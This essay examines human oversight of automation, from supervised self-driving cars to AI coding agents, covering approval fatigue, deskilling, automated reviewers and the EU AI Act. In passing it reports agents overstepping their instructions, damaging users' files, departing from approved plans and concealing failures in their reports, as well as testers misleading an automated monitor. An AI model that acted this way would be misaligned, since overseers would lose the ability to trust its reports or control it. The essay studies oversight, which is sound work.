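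The individual studies' results were mixed on both points. Some found that automation lowered workload, others found no change, and one found that supervising the system for a long time raised it. One study found slightly longer glances at the touchscreen but no increase in the total time drivers spent looking away. Some of the disagreement about workload may come from how it was measured, since questionnaires, heart rate and reaction times often give different results. An average close to zero could also hide cases where supervision was tiring and others where it was restful. The finding about attention is more relevant to takeovers, though Vasta and Biondi compared how people drove, not how well they took over.

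Drivers using automation don't always look away from the road. An earlier review, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014), covered systems that controlled both steering and speed. Drivers using them completed about two and a half times as many tasks on an in-car display as drivers in manual control. Their situation awareness fell below that of manual drivers when they took up other tasks, but it could be better when experimenters told them to look out for objects around the car, or they had some other reason to. Automation gives people spare attention, as it gave the 747 pilots, and how well they take over depends partly on how they have been using it.

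Driver monitoring is meant to keep that attention on the road. Early consumer systems checked that the driver touched the steering wheel from time to time. Unlike a sensor in the wheel, a camera can detect where the driver is looking. After the Tempe crash, Uber brought back the second operator and began to monitor operators' attention in real time, which the NTSB considered a start. The NTSB also recommended that the US road-safety regulator require safety assessments from companies testing self-driving cars, and check that their plans included adequate monitoring of the people supervising the cars. Even a good camera may not detect that a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about something else. The 747 pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight about a fifth of the time when the autopilot was on.

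An alert also uses some of the time the driver needs. If a camera in the Tempe car had sounded an alarm after the operator looked down for two seconds, it would have gone off about four seconds before the impact, as the car came out of the bend. She would then have had about two seconds to look up, recognise the danger and brake hard enough to stop. Drivers on the test track took slightly longer than that on average to respond to an urgent alert, so the alarm might have slowed the car without preventing the collision.

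## Can people stay in charge of advanced AI?

Supervising an AI agent can be much harder than supervising a partly automated car, where the driver watches one machine do a task the driver also knows how to do. A developer might ask an agent to fix a fault in a billing system, and the agent then reads dozens of files, rewrites several, runs commands and reports that it has finished. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising such systems weakens the abilities that supervision depends on.

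*Human oversight* means the arrangements by which people monitor, correct, stop or override an automated system. AI agents produce plans, commands and code faster than anyone can read them, so users take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Because the agent does the work, users also get less practice at it, and beginners may never learn it. Users then become worse at judging the agent's output and approve more of it. If developers train agents on these approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to approve. This last step is a prediction, but there is at least some evidence for the earlier ones.

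Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. They argue that users will not adapt to agents the way they learned how far to trust search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and because agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. They agree that better explanations and activity logs would help, but not that these would solve the problem, since people seldom read explanations closely and a wrong explanation can increase trust in a wrong action. They also say that nobody has shown that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, and that training on human ratings cannot achieve this if the raters have stopped paying attention. Their reply about adaptation is the weakest, because it relies on users' own reports and a study of brain activity during essay writing, neither of which measures how well people oversee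 agents.

### What differs from the cockpit

Agents can produce far more than a person has time to read. OpenAI reported that by May 2026, about a quarter of the individual users it sampled had given its coding agent, Codex, at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. Checking such work thoroughly could take up much of the time the agent saved.

The person supervising an AI system is usually also its user. Uber's test operator was paid only to watch the car, but a developer using AI wants to finish a task, and every careful check delays it.

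Users often only approve or refuse an agent's commands before it runs them. They have more time to decide than pilots and drivers do, because the agent waits for an answer while an aircraft or car keeps moving, but this helps only if they use the time. Approving is also a passive role, and someone who has approved a hundred steps may still have little idea how to finish the job without the agent.

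### Approval fatigue

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent and described *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A high approval rate does not prove inattention, since most of the commands are probably safe. To measure attention, researchers need to know how often people refuse commands they should refuse.

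Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

Real users could do several times better than these testers and still miss most dangerous commands. They may do better because people may take more care with their own projects. Some of the testers' decline may also reflect who they were rather than fatigue, if those who clicked through prompts quickly reached the fiftieth sooner. The result also comes from Anthropic, which published it to explain why it was making an automated check the default.

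Even an attentive user may not be able to tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt did not make the effects clear. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

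Many experienced users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 per cent) or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17 per cent). The interruption rate therefore doesn't measure how often users catch a dangerous action.

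Finished work can also go unreviewed. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent-written code changes that software projects accepted in May and June 2026. No second person had reviewed 44.3 per cent of them, although the person who started the agent may have read some.

### Do people lose the skill to check?

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review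 of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

But other changes between the two periods could have contributed. The later patients may have had fewer growths to find, for instance if doctors tended to use the AI on patients they thought were at higher risk. Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may have been searching less carefully rather than losing skill. The speed of the fall gives some reason to suspect less careful searching, because skills usually fade over many months without practice, and these doctors never stopped doing unaided examinations.

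A Norwegian trial found no such fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7 per cent of examinations before and 30.0 per cent after. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary, because they tested doctors after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more growths with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The trial was too small to rule out a real decline. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, which is nearly as large as the Polish one.

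Beginners may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. The 52 engineers, most of them junior, had 35 minutes to write two features and then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer most needs. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

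How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four engineers who delegated everything averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, while seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65 per cent. But they chose these approaches themselves, and the groups were tiny. The quiz also came immediately after the task, so it didn't measure what people would remember months later.

The overall effect varied across other trials. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one trial with 211 participants in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which access lowered those scores by about 0.42. In both, people did worse when they had the AI produce answers than when they used it for explanations or hints.

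### How a better checker can weaken its reviewers

None of these studies followed an organisation for years. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use a mathematical model to explore how *verification capacity* might change over that time. Verification capacity is people's ability to detect a specified error without the automated checker they normally use.

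Reviewers in the model have evidence from basic checks that anyone can make, from their own trained skill and from the automated checker. The model measures all of this evidence on one scale so that it can be added up. If the total is *E*, and reviewers wrongly reject 5 per cent of sound work, the probability that they detect an error is

Φ(√*E* − 1.645)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50 per cent. The threshold of 1.645 keeps false alarms at 5 per cent. Basic checks always contribute 0.25 to *E*.

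The organisation decides how much to spend on practice and training. It bears the full cost of missed errors, knows that unused skill fades, and tries to minimise its total expected costs. A checker that contributes 2.25 brings *E* to 2.5 before any skill is added, and the first unit of skill raises detection from about 47 to 59 per cent. With a checker that contributes 16, the same unit raises detection only from 99.1 to 99.4 per cent. Practice then costs more than it saves, so the organisation stops paying for it.

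| | Weaker checker | Stronger checker |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the checker | 2.25 | 16 |
| Share of routine work kept for practice | 100% | 0% |
| Evidence from human skill after a long run | 5.12 | 0.48 |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors detected ten periods after it fails | 77.8% | 71.5% |

With the stronger checker working, *E* is 0.25 + 0.48 + 16 = 16.73, and its square root is 4.09. When the checker fails, *E* drops to 0.73, its square root drops to 0.85, and reviewers detect only 21.5 per cent of errors.

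Gan and Gan chose these numbers to illustrate a mechanism and did not measure them in a real organisation. The result depends on skill and the checker being substitutes. If a tool's output takes an expert to interpret, a better tool could make expertise more valuable.

Over a long period that includes failures, the organisation in the model misses 8.8 per cent of errors with the stronger checker and 15.0 per cent with the weaker one. Giving up practice is reasonable if only the average matters, but not if the organisation must still catch most errors during a failure. In the illustration, ensuring that the organisation with the stronger checker always catches at least 50 per cent of errors would add about 15 per cent to its costs.

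Training that starts when the checker fails may come too late. Suppose that reviewers need a skill level of 1, lose 10 per cent of their skill each period, and get no benefit from new training until three periods of loss have passed. If they start at 1, they fall to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729. To still be at 1 after three periods, they need to start at 1/0.729, or about 1.37, which means having 37 per cent more skill than the task requires on the day the checker fails. If training took twice as long to help, they would need 88 per cent more than the task requires. They can manage with less extra skill if checking by hand during the failure keeps their skills up, or if trainees are already about to qualify.

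### Which remedies might work

Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate friction, such as making users record their own judgement before they see the AI agent's, or name the assumption on which an approval depends. They note early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Too much friction may also make oversight less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes more likely to approve requests without thinking as they accumulate. In this model, referring every action to the reviewer is less safe than referring only some.

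Asking people to make fewer, larger decisions may work better. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Plans give people more to disagree about, so closer attention may not fully explain the difference. An agent may also depart from the plan its user approved.

Rotating reviewers and enforcing breaks should help with fatigue, as breaks did in the vigilance experiments. But Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so rest alone would not make them reliable.

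Regular unaided work helps prevent the loss of skill, and regulators already require it in some professions. As Gan and Gan describe, a US reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. Operators also rehearse specified abnormal events and take an operating test every year. US airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type in the previous 90 days.

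A minimum amount of practice does not guarantee competence. The long-haul captains in the 2014 simulator study landed more often than the minimum on average, yet some still flew the manual approach outside the limits. The reactor rules are a better model for AI oversight because they also require performance tests. Gan and Gan suggest that organisations require a minimum amount of checking without AI, test reviewers regularly, and supervise those who fall short until they are ready to work alone again.

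To test reviewers, an organisation can plant known errors in work it has already verified, then count both the errors they miss and their false alarms. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, it could tell whether reviewers are far below the required standard, but could not reliably detect a small decline. Reviewers may also do well on the planted errors but miss kinds that nobody thought to include. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring can turn into workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well without checking any better.

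### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to spot anomalies, interpret outputs, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

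Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how an organisation should show that they can manage when an automated check is unavailable. It requires nothing like the quarterly shifts that reactor operators must work. An organisation could therefore appoint a well-trained overseer who has not done the underlying work for years.

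### Replacing the reviewer

If people are poor reviewers, automated checks could replace them. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. The testers refused only six commands that it would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the detection rate by less than one percentage point. OpenAI's Codex offers a similar check when the agent asks to act outside a restricted workspace. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this check reduced stops for human approval about 200-fold and refused 90.3 per cent of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

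These results support automating routine approvals, but they give weaker support for removing people altogether. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewer, and that it is not shown what an agent does inside the workspace. An earlier version of Anthropic's check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which its agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. Users know best what they have consented to, so prompting them only when consent is unclear may use their attention better than prompting them about everything. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

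Another proposal is for people to keep authority over an AI's goals and the power to shut it down, even if they cannot check each step. Anthropic similarly argues that oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. Stopping a system takes much less skill than taking over its work, and Bainbridge favoured automatic shutdown where it was simple and cheap. But people still need to know when to intervene. The operator in Tempe could have braked at any time but did not see the reason to until it was too late.

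Both proposals become harder to carry out when the AI outperforms its reviewers. Bainbridge called it impossible to monitor a better decision-maker, and practice cannot help people recognise an error that no human can understand. Automated checks can still work where a result is easier to verify than to produce, as when a program can be tested. But people have to decide what to test, and they cannot measure how often a checker misses errors that they cannot identify themselves.

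People can set goals and limits without being better than the AI at its work. They don't need to follow its reasoning to withhold access to a live database, for example, or to impose a delay before any irreversible action. They may still miss harm that doesn't show up in the results, especially since agents sometimes give reports that conceal their failures, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. An organisation that depends on an AI for essential work can switch it off only if the organisation can manage without that work for a while, or has people or another system able to do it.
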